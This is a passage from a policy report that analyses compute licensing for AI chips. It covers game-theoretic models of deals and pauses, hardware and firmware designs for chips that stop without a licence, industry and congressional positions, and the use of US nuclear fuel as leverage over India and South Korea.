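Stafford and Trager start from a given gap and ask whether a deal would hold, while Bas and Coe ask when two states would make one. Bas and Coe's *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) models a state that is pursuing nuclear weapons and an opponent that wants to stop it. It follows their earlier model without deals, from *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In that earlier model, the opponent sees the weapons programme only imperfectly and waits to attack until success seems imminent. It may wait too long, or attack a programme that was less advanced than it thought.

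Bas and Coe add the possibility of a deal to their model and find that the two sides can make one only if conflict would occur without it. A deal is most likely either early, when one side's programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. A state that breaks an early deal faces sanctions, while one that breaks a late deal faces immediate conflict. A late deal also has to be more generous, since the state with the programme is giving up more.

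That generosity can prevent the early deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the opponent offers terms worth 4 now, and the state expects terms worth 10 if its programme gets close to a bomb. If the state thinks it has a 50% chance of getting that far, and would otherwise end up with nothing, continuing is worth 5, so it refuses the offer. At a 30% chance, continuing is worth only 3, so it accepts.

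Given the earlier model, the middle is probably so unpromising because the opponent has no suitable threat. Sanctions no longer outweigh the value of a programme this advanced, but the opponent would still rather watch than attack, so it cannot yet credibly threaten immediate war.

Bas and Coe tested their model's predictions against the history of bargaining over states' nuclear programmes and found support for them. Theirs is the only one of the four models that has been tested systematically. However, few states have had a nuclear programme worth bargaining over, and a small set of cases can fit several theories.

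The recipient's own chip industry is probably the compute licence's counterpart to the weapons programme. Once that industry is strong, withholding foreign chips does the recipient little harm, and the supplier needs a harsher threat. A compute licence therefore suits early deals, and given Huawei's progress, China may already be past that stage. Chinese officials also have a reason to turn down a licence now if they expect to bargain from a stronger position in two or three years.

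The comparison has limits. A state that might abandon a weapons programme would not abandon a chip industry, because the industry earns money whether or not it ever supports a dangerous AI system. A supplier is also unlikely to go to war over an oversized training run, so there might be nothing to enforce a late deal. Finally, the theory is about weapons rather than goods on order, so it does not cover a supplier that loses sales by enforcing a deal or a recipient that has stockpiled chips.

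### When the punishment is a race

In an appendix to their study of rule-enforcing chips, Aarne and Petrie model whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement that restrains both of them and relies on such chips.

If both blocs keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 1. If one starts to cheat in secret, the other eventually finds out and abandons the limits as well. The race that follows may end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. P(doom) is the probability of that. Otherwise one bloc wins and receives U(W), and the loser gets 0. The bloc that cheated first has a head start, and P(W|D) is its chance of winning. Multiplying the three quantities gives what it can expect from cheating, so the agreement is stable if

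U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie's example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. Multiplying U(W) by 1 − P(doom) gives 1.35, so a bloc keeps the agreement as long as its chance of winning after a breach is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. They think fast detection would keep the chance well below that, because a bloc caught cheating immediately has almost no head start and wins about half the time.

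Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for U(W) as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U(W) anywhere from 2 to 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. The 10% risk is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised that figure to 10% because they needed the risk in a world without coordination.

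If U(W), the value of winning, is 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.56, so even a small head start could tempt a bloc to cheat. With U(W) still at 2, raising P(doom) to one in three brings the threshold back up to 0.75.

If P(doom) is high enough, no head start makes cheating worthwhile. A chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so cheating never pays when U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, which means

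P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

Aarne and Petrie print this condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which does not follow from their formula. With U(W) at 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, but the printed condition gives 67%. The error makes agreements look less stable than they are when U(W) is below 2, and more stable when it is above 2. If winning is worth 4, the printed condition implies that an agreement is stable at any P(doom) above 25%, when the correct threshold is 75%. At a P(doom) of 30%, a cheat with even odds of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, which is more than the 1 it gets by complying. The error does not affect the 0.74 threshold, which comes from the correct formula.

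This model does not include revocation, but it could be added through its effect on each side's chance of winning after a breach. Suppose a recipient that cheats would have an 80% chance of winning. Its expected payoff from cheating is 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08, so it cheats. If the supplier can cut off the recipient's compute on discovering the breach, and this lowers the chance to 65%, the expected payoff falls to 0.88 and the recipient complies. The same calculation applies to the supplier. If it can break the agreement itself and switch off the recipient's chips on the same day, its own chance of winning might be 90%. Breaking the agreement would then be worth 1.22 to the supplier, making it more likely to cheat than the recipient.

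Aarne and Petrie see a version of this danger when several states have to approve updates to the chips' software. A state that had secretly disabled the rules on its own chips could refuse to approve the next update, and everyone else's chips would stop working. Aarne and Petrie also point out that enforcing rules on the chip can make successful cheating more dangerous, because the cheater's rivals are still bound by them. If the hardware only verifies compliance, both sides can abandon the limits at once. That shortens the cheater's head start but leaves a great deal of unrestricted compute available for the race.

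It is harder to get a leader to join an agreement than to keep two equally matched blocs in one. On the central figures, a bloc with an 80% chance of winning an open race would refuse, though only just. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker bloc could offer it concessions. On these figures, the concessions would have to raise the leader's payoff from the agreement by about 8%.

The weakest assumption is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. They also assume that any discovered violation, however small, ends the agreement, which rules out the partial cuts that a licence allows.

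### How compute growth shortens the time to respond

A cheater's head start depends on how fast it can advance before the other side reacts, and that speed changes as chips accumulate. In Gan's two-country example, deterring a secret advance required only a 32% chance of detection. Gan also calculates how long the pause in that example could last.

The leader begins six months ahead. If it stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has less to absorb as it gets closer. The leader therefore has 12 months to detect the follower's secret progress and restart its own programme.

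During the pause, neither country's AI gets more capable, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. Although the visible gap between the two countries stays the same, a follower that starts cheating one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

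A shorter window gives inspectors less time. If they uncover secret programmes at an average rate of m a month, their chance of uncovering one within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). Monitoring that has a 32% chance of success at the start of the pause has only about a 17% chance after two years. This almost halves p in the compliance condition, while g, q and V stay the same.

The two countries could pay for more monitoring, but only up to a point. With Gan's payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for an unanswered secret advance, neither will spend more than 1.5. A monitoring rate of m costs each country 27 × m, which puts the highest affordable rate at 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Deterring a secret advance requires

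m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Dividing 0.383 by the highest affordable rate gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9. After that, monitoring enough to deter a breach would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

| Assumption that changes | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
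|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

The game stops applying at month 31.8, but cooperation does not fail then. From that month, a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36.

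Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and more reason to pay for inspectors.

All of these dates are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also assumed. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. The scenario's own risks of catastrophe are much higher. Using them delays the point at which a threat to restart becomes believable, and the agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

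Gan also has to assume that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the calibrated model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts, in month 39.6. A government that cared only about reaching that level first would have no reason to cheat in this way.

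Countries with similar amounts of compute have less time to catch each other cheating, and this result is more secure than the model's dates. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the standard monitoring cost the pause could never begin. This is a problem for compute licences, because a supplier that rewards a recipient with large deliveries of chips moves it closer to the leader's level of compute. Gan's leader is safer with a weak follower, unlike the leader in Stafford and Trager's model, which needs a follower strong enough to threaten a race.

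A licence could also help if it limited how many chips a country may install, not just how it uses them. Gan assumes that no agreement affects the growth of compute. Without that growth, the catch-up time would not shrink during the pause, and there would be no closing date. Slower growth would help too, though modestly at first. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the flow of ideas from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. On these figures, protecting research secrets would gain more time than restricting chips.

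Gan models a single round of decisions, without false alarms or later renegotiation. The injured country can restart its own research, but it has no compute access to withdraw and no customers to lose. A model of a licensing agreement would need to include both, as well as what happens at each renewal.

### The missing model of a licence

No published model appears to solve the licence game, in which a supplier grants access to compute, a recipient invests based on that access, and the supplier decides whether to withdraw it after a suspected breach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and Belfield offer designs and informal arguments instead.

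The closest formal work, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), examines how changing the price of compute affects competitors that divide their spending between making AI more capable and making it safer. Raising the price for evenly matched competitors makes them safer only if performance improves with scale faster than safety does. A sufficiently large subsidy to one competitor can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely. But subsidising a competitor that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than the others often makes everyone less safe.

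That last result matters for a licence because cheap or plentiful compute for well-behaved recipients works much like a subsidy. A supplier that rewarded a recipient for being slightly more careful than its rivals could add to the danger, even if the recipient kept every promise. But the price in this model does not depend on conduct, so nobody loses a subsidy for breaking a rule, and the model does not test whether the threat of losing one would make recipients comply.

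Yoon and colleagues have modelled export controls as a game between the state that imposes them and its rival. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they found that controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation, while controls that are too lax allow evasion to continue. The best controls lie in between and keep compliance costs manageable for companies. This model captures the substitution problem better than any of the four above, but it covers denying supply to a rival rather than making supply depend on the rival's conduct.

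A model of the licence game would have to let the recipient choose how much to invest, how many chips to hoard and how fast to develop its own, knowing that the supplier might revoke access with or without a breach. The supplier would choose how much compute to grant and for how long, knowing that each delivery makes the recipient a more capable rival. The model would also have to include mistaken accusations, which neither Gan nor Aarne and Petrie include. It remains open whether any amount of access is large enough to deter the recipient from cheating and still leaves the supplier better off honouring the deal than ending it.

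## Whether chips can be switched off from a distance

A supplier can cancel an order or close a cloud account without the customer's cooperation. Stopping chips already in another country's data centre is harder, because the owner controls the building and every cable that enters it. Petrie notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that their owner has disconnected and shielded. Designers therefore make the chip stop by itself unless it receives fresh permission, so an owner who blocks outside messages also blocks the permission the chip needs to keep running.

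### How a chip checks its licence

Petrie's 2024 design puts the lock in firmware. Its licences are the signed files that owners might hoard, each allowing one chip a set number of clock cycles. Each file also carries a serial number. The regulator signs it with a secret key, and the chip stores a matching public key, which can confirm the signature but cannot produce one. The chip then works through four steps:

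1. At start-up, it checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware, and refuses to start otherwise.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher serial number than any it has used before, sets a sensible allowance and carries a genuine signature. If it finds none, it reports that it needs a licence and does no computing.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can now use the chip normally.
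4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Switching off the power wipes any remaining allowance, so an owner cannot save part of a licence for later. The regulator needs no connection to the chip. The owner of an isolated data centre could email the regulator a list of chip identities and load the licences it sends back.

Petrie's sample licence lasts about six days. If a fleet's renewals are spread evenly and nobody has hoarded spare licences, refusing to renew them would stop half the chips within three days and the rest within six. A training run that needed the whole fleet would start slowing down on the first day.

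The design relies on fairly common hardware features. The chip must reject unsigned firmware and, through rollback protection, older signed versions that lack the lock. It also needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, to hold its identity and the serial numbers. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists signed firmware and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the H100 must have protected memory too, because rollback protection has to store the oldest acceptable version number somewhere. The brief does not specify how much of that memory is free, so the case for locking H100s rested on a reading of public documents, and nobody outside Nvidia could easily check it.

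The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, so whoever can sign new firmware can replace that key or remove the lock. A government using this system would need the chipmaker's cooperation for as long as the chips ran, and the recipient would have to trust the chipmaker as well as the government.

### Locks built into the silicon

A firmware lock depends on a few components, so one weakness could be enough to defeat it. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads the lock across the chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" each control a minor but essential operation, such as part of an addition or the routing of data, and prevent it from running without a current licence. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

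Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Every block generates a random number and accepts only a licence made for that number. Its allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers up.

The signing keys then become extremely valuable. A thief who copied them could license any chip, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends backups in several countries, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days so that a broken network connection doesn't halt a data centre. These precautions reduce e, the chance that a compliant recipient loses access.

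### Rules that several states set

An ordinary operating licence permits either all work on a chip or none. A more ambitious proposal from 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would let the hardware distinguish between kinds of work. It places a second processor, the "guarantee processor", between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor monitors the data and instructions going in and out, and can block an operation that breaks a rule, such as one that would take a training run over an agreed compute limit. It can also certify that a model stayed below the limit without revealing how much compute the developer used.

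Both processors sit in a sealed enclosure. If someone tampers with it, the device erases its secret keys and, in stricter versions, destroys the AI chip. The states in charge could change the rules through signed updates, due perhaps every three months, and a device that missed one would stop working.

A fixed rule cannot respond to a breach that happens outside the chip, such as a government turning inspectors away. The proposal therefore includes operating licences that an authority can refuse to renew, either for all use of the chip or only for large training runs. With the second kind, a supplier could stop a recipient's frontier training without shutting down its hospitals' software.

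The designers also suggest a "baseline ruleset", a list of uses that no one can ever revoke. It might cover small clusters, or particular models with approved safeguards. This would protect recipients from the worst forms of hold-up but reduce V somewhat. Mistakes in the list would also be hard to correct, since a chip's owner could decline any update that narrowed it, and a loophole might last as long as the hardware.

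### When a state holds the chips

A recipient planning a secret breach wants to hide any tampering with the chips' locks. Once the supplier knows about the breach and has revoked the licence, the recipient can attack the locks openly, with all the engineers and equipment it has.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, because nobody can make it impossible. This standard is sensible for detection because a broken seal raises p, but it does little to preserve V once the recipient no longer minds being caught. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) therefore want hardware that has to restrict future use to have an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get past the controls.

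A lock can be useful even if a state can eventually break it. Suppose a government needs 32,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months, as in the earlier calculation, and its engineers can unlock 200 chips a day (an invented figure). Unlocking enough chips would take 160 days, delaying the run by about five months, which might be long enough for negotiations or other penalties to work. A firmware flaw could be far worse, because it might let the engineers unlock every chip running that version at once.

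Even Petrie's silicon design is mainly meant to stop a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie makes no firm claim that it would stop states, and treats defending against a government that attacks the chips openly as the "ambitious" case.

Better protection usually takes longer to introduce:

| Type of lock | Time before first use | Chips already sold | Main cost | Resistance to a state holding the chips |
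|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | About 1 year | Covered if owners install it | Testing and running the licence system | Weak |
| Added processor and enclosure | Up to 2 years to design and test, then installation | Covered if engineers can reach them | Extra parts, harder cooling and repairs | Better, though easier to separate from the chip |
| Lock built into the chip | 1 to 4 years | Not covered | Redesigning the chip | Strongest, but untested |

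The one-year figure comes from Petrie (2024) and assumes a willing chipmaker. The estimate for added hardware comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which estimates that one version of the flexible guarantees could be ready for existing chips in under two years. It also says that most verification technology needs years of research, and that inspectors could often take its place. Inspectors can count chips and report a forbidden run, but they can't stop a government from continuing it.

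Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1–2%, rising to 5% if regulations required the hardware and 20% with high-level political support. For a $10 billion data centre, that is between $100 million and $2 billion. False alarms would add to the cost. If each enclosure had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of wrongly destroying its chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about two a week. The chips would be a small loss, but each failure could interrupt a training run.

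### How many chips could carry a lock

As far as public documents show, no chip now in use has a built-in lock of this kind. Firmware updates could in principle add locks to many of these chips. The H100 began shipping in late 2022. If installed compute has doubled every year since, machines from before 2023 make up only about a sixteenth of today's total. Most Nvidia compute could therefore be eligible for a firmware lock if later models kept the H100's security features and have enough spare protected memory. But an American licence could not cover Huawei's chips, and eligible chips stay unlocked until someone writes the update and the owners install it.

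A lock built into new chips would take full effect only once they had replaced the unlocked chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, which suggests that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Adding one to four years to redesign the chips gives 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers had started work in December 2026, locked chips would have displaced unlocked ones at the frontier between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment. It warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few countries for that long. By then, a recipient might be buying chips from another supplier.

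Old chips remain usable after newer ones overtake them. Suppose 10 million unlocked chips are in use when locked ones first go on sale, and total compute doubles every year. After three years the unlocked chips provide only an eighth of all compute, but if none has worn out, all 10 million still work. That is over 300 times as many as the forbidden run above requires. Introducing locked chips a year later would double the number of unlocked ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes the same argument for preferring methods that engineers can add to existing chips.

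### What existed by December 2026

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing AI rules. It rated cloud companies' billing records as ready to use, but classed on-chip metering, which an operating licence needs in order to count down, as a plausible idea without a working prototype. It also rated enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms. The H100 chip has counters that track its operations, and adapting them would be the cheapest approach to metering, but they were designed for debugging and not built to withstand a hostile owner.

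No prototype exists, so outsiders have had little to test. Petrie wanted independent researchers to try to break the firmware design, since a chipmaker might care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers than about security. Independent testing is especially needed because most estimates of whether these mechanisms are feasible come from a small group of people who also propose them. Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra functions on Intel's processors, shows that licensing a chip's functions is practical. But its customers are businesses that might want to avoid a fee, and they have much less to gain from breaking the lock than a state in an AI race would.

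Nvidia has opposed off-switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He distinguished such controls from optional software that the customer runs. Petrie's warnings about stolen and destroyed keys lend some support to his concern about exploitation.

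Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, began on those terms. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes it as a free service that monitors the health and integrity of a customer's chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. At the time, the software covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024.

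The US Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced chips through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

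The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that by 9 December the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The same package would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. For the newest chips, the tracking rules would therefore mostly affect buyers in other countries, from which smugglers might send the chips on to China.

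Technology that tracks a chip can also help disable it. A trusted server can send a chip a challenge and time the signed reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the chip has to pass this check to keep running, whoever operates the servers could stop it by refusing to run the check, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges. A location requirement with an automatic penalty would therefore give the supplier much of the power of an operating licence.

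In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features, as well as claims that Nvidia's remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. But an operating licence would deliberately create the remote shutdown power the regulator feared, and China would have to accept it to buy the chips.

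The flexible guarantees proposal relies on open chip designs. Experts from both sides would review the designs and take sample chips apart to check that they matched, and several states would have to approve changes to the rules. This could address the fear of a hidden switch. China would still have to accept an openly declared switch, and would probably do so only if American data centres had one too.

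### What a faster cut-off changes

Engineering determines how quickly a revocation takes effect and how many chips it reaches. Both affect the supplier's decision to revoke.

Suppose the earlier supplier, whose reputation is worth 15, can revoke only an export licence. It might then act too late and avert harm worth just 5. By revoking, it would gain 20 and lose 35 (20 in revenue and 15 from retaliation), so it would do nothing. If it could instead revoke an operating licence and stop the run in time, its gain would rise to 40 and it would act.

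Better technology can't supply the rest of the motive to revoke a licence. The supplier with a reputation worth only 5 would still renew it. Retaliation might also rise above 15, because shutting down working data centres is more hostile than cancelling an order. If it rose to 25, the supplier would lose 45 by revoking, and even the one with a reputation worth 15 would leave the chips running.

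## Nuclear fuel and finance as leverage, 1974 to 1993

No government has yet switched off another country's AI chips, but the United States once had a comparable hold over other countries' nuclear reactors. It sold the reactors, lent customers the money to buy them, and supplied the fuel. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, US officials tried to use the fuel and the loans to stop customers from building bombs.

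### Why fuel ties a reactor to its supplier

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most power reactors need between 2% and 5%, and raising the share, called enrichment, takes a large and expensive plant. Operators replace part of the fuel every year or two, so a country without an enrichment plant has to keep buying enriched uranium from a country that has one. In the early 1970s Western Europe and Japan relied on American enriched uranium (Sarkar, 2019, *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*). Canada's CANDU reactors burn natural uranium, so their owners don't need an enrichment supplier.

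The same industry can produce material for bombs. An enrichment plant can keep enriching uranium until it is fit for a weapon. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate. After 1974, American policy aimed mainly to stop customers from acquiring either kind of plant.

Fuel supply is closer to an operating licence than to an export licence, because a reactor stops without fuel, whereas a chip runs for years after delivery. Helmeci and Goldman (2025), in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance*, still see fuel as the greatest source of leverage in the nuclear supply chain, ahead of reactor designs. But a reactor's owner can store several years of fuel or buy it from a rival supplier, and neither is easy with a signed key that only one authority can issue.

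Fuel and compute are also alike in that a supplier that cuts off access cannot recover the valuable product already made with them, whether plutonium from a reactor or a finished model from a training run. The plutonium at Tarapur, a power station near Bombay, eventually gave India leverage over the United States.

### Tarapur and the 1978 law

In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build Tarapur and to supply its fuel for thirty years. The American government lent $72 million for construction, over forty years at 0.75% interest, with nothing to repay for the first ten. India accepted IAEA inspections at Tarapur but kept some of its other nuclear facilities closed to inspectors.

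The plutonium for the 1974 test came from one of the closed facilities, a research reactor called CIRUS. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied its heavy water, which slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a reaction. US officials had warned India in 1970 not to use American materials in explosives. India's ambassador nevertheless claimed that the device was entirely Indian, and the State Department at first backed this claim but later abandoned it. The explosion was easy to detect, but establishing whose material had gone into the device took longer.

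Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. It gave customers two years to put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection ("full-scope safeguards"). After that, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, had to refuse fuel to any country that had not done so. The president could overrule the commission, but Congress could then block the export if both chambers voted against it within sixty days.

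The law made refusal the default, much like a licence that lapses, but it also provided a way to override it. It changed the terms of an existing deal by requiring India to accept full-scope safeguards, which it had not promised in 1963, to receive fuel that the United States had already promised.

Carter kept supplying fuel while the two governments negotiated. ThePrint's *When President Jimmy Carter lobbied US Congress to allow sales of uranium* reports that he overruled the commission in April 1978 to release more than eight tonnes, and that summer promised Prime Minister Morarji Desai to make every effort the law allowed. Another shipment followed in March 1979. The American negotiators wanted full-scope safeguards and a promise of no more nuclear explosions. India refused both and eventually broke off the safeguards talks, conceding only that inspections at Tarapur would continue, which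 it had already agreed to.

### The argument over the 1980 shipment

When the grace period ended, two Indian orders totalling about 38 tons of fuel were outstanding. The commission rejected them, and on 19 June 1980 Carter overruled it again. He argued to Congress that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement and consider itself free to reprocess the fuel it already had. Shipping more, he said, would preserve the inspections and American control over the used fuel.

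Two committees of the U.S. Senate (1980) were holding hearings that week. Their first witness, Henry Rowen of Stanford University, accepted that India would draw this conclusion and called it blackmail. The used fuel at Tarapur already contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, which Rowen described as a hostage. If the United States kept supplying fuel until 1993, India would have about two tons of plutonium and, on its own reading of the agreement, no further obligations.

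A Nagasaki-type bomb needs roughly 6 or 7 kilograms of plutonium, so 1,000 kilograms would be enough for about 150, although plutonium from power reactors is harder to use. Each shipment therefore gave India more to threaten with and left the United States with fewer shipments to withhold.

This complicates the supplier's side of the earlier calculation. The supplier whose reputation was worth 15 would gain 40 by revoking and lose 35, so it would revoke. But suppose that revoking also releases the recipient from inspections worth 20 to the supplier. The gain then falls to 20, less than the loss of 35, so the supplier would not revoke. A compute licence that grants inspection rights in return for access would have the same weakness, since revoking it would end the supplier's access to the recipient's data centres when it had most reason to inspect them.

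Rowen proposed that the United States supply new fuel only if India returned the used fuel. It could forgive part of the Tarapur loan, of which India had repaid only $11 million, as payment for the plutonium. The Soviet Union already required most of its customers to return used fuel, so its terms might be safer. Rowen therefore wasn't much troubled by the argument, made by the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy among others, that India would turn to Moscow if Washington refused.

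Both sides also appealed to America's reputation. Supporters of the shipment wanted customers to see the United States as a supplier that honoured its contracts. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had helped to write the 1978 law, was more concerned that other countries would ask for exemptions if India got one, and Senator John Glenn thought it would be extremely difficult to refuse them. In this report's terms, Carter's side was protecting assurance, while the senators were concerned with q, the chance that a supplier revokes after a breach.

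Rowen had a good reply to the worry that punishing India would make other customers doubt American supply. Japanese and European officials had told him that they saw a difference between India's conduct and their own, and that continued shipments made American policy look unserious. If they meant it, the United States could have punished India without alarming them. But India thought the United States had also committed a breach, and the 1978 law gave that complaint some substance.

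Rowen also doubted that India needed the fuel urgently. He believed it had enough for several years, though Indian officials had long warned of a shortage. He suggested that Congress could postpone the decision.

The House of Representatives voted to block the shipment. Carter telephoned about half a dozen senators, and the Senate rejected the motion by 48 votes to 46. Two switched votes would have stopped the shipment. An Indian official could reasonably have estimated q beforehand at about one half, even though a statute was supposed to settle the matter in advance.

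### France takes over the supply

American deliveries nevertheless stopped soon afterwards. When Indira Gandhi visited Washington in 1982, President Reagan agreed that France could supply the fuel instead, and India and France announced their deal that November. This let the United States obey its own law while Tarapur kept running.

The replacement arrived 29 months after the Senate hearing. If India had three years of fuel in 1980, as Rowen's testimony suggests is possible, it would not have run out before the French deal was ready, even if supplies had been cut off completely that June. In the earlier formula, V = v × (H − T), the reserve T would have exceeded the replacement time H. The cut-off might have lasted longer if the American government hadn't helped to soften it, so V was probably above zero. Even so, a single power station was not a large stake for a country determined to keep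 its nuclear options open.

The used fuel stayed in dispute. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief written about nine years before the agreement was due to end, records that India wanted to extract the plutonium and claimed the right to do so. India also claimed the right to use the plutonium for any purpose after 1993, including weapons. The brief argues that the United States could forbid the extraction, and that India's stated intentions for 1993 already amounted to a breach. It recommends asking France to suspend deliveries and, if India still gave no assurances, demanding early repayment of American aid loans.

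It argued for acting at once because the power to withhold fuel would expire with the agreement. This is the problem of the known last round. In 1980 India still had thirteen years of promised fuel to lose, but by 1992 it would have only one, and nearly twice as much plutonium in store. The end date had looked harmless in 1963, but India came to hold that it would owe nothing after that date.

The agreement ended in 1993 without the full-scope safeguards that Congress wanted, and the United States did not insist on them when it reopened nuclear trade with India in 2008. American fuel had perhaps secured continued inspections at Tarapur and a delay in reprocessing, which were worthwhile but much smaller concessions.

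### South Korea: new credit and an old alliance

The United States did better with South Korea, although it chose not to use nuclear fuel as leverage. In 1974 American intelligence learned that President Park Chung-hee was seeking nuclear weapons and that his government was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, traces Park's motive largely to the American decision in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops. Park feared that the United States would abandon South Korea if wider American strategy required it. The United States therefore had to make a credible threat to a government that already doubted its commitment to South Korea.

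Canada applied the first effective pressure. South Korea wanted Canadian reactors, and Canada made the sale conditional on ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea did in the spring of 1975. Park kept the weapons programme going anyway, and it was not formally suspended until December 1976 (Carnegie Endowment, 2017).

In September 1975 Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shin-yong refused to cancel the French contract. He said the plant was for research and pointed out that Japan was doing the same. The following month the South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. When an American official replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs, the ambassador called the point "devastating".

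Habib and Lord (1975) set out what to threaten next in *Korean Reprocessing*, a secret memo for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The US government would threaten to withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, South Korea's second American reactor, and warn that future nuclear cooperation was at risk. The memo ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, ending private nuclear trade or threatening the alliance. Habib and Lord thought South Korean officials believed the Americans were bluffing, and acknowledged that other suppliers reduced American leverage.

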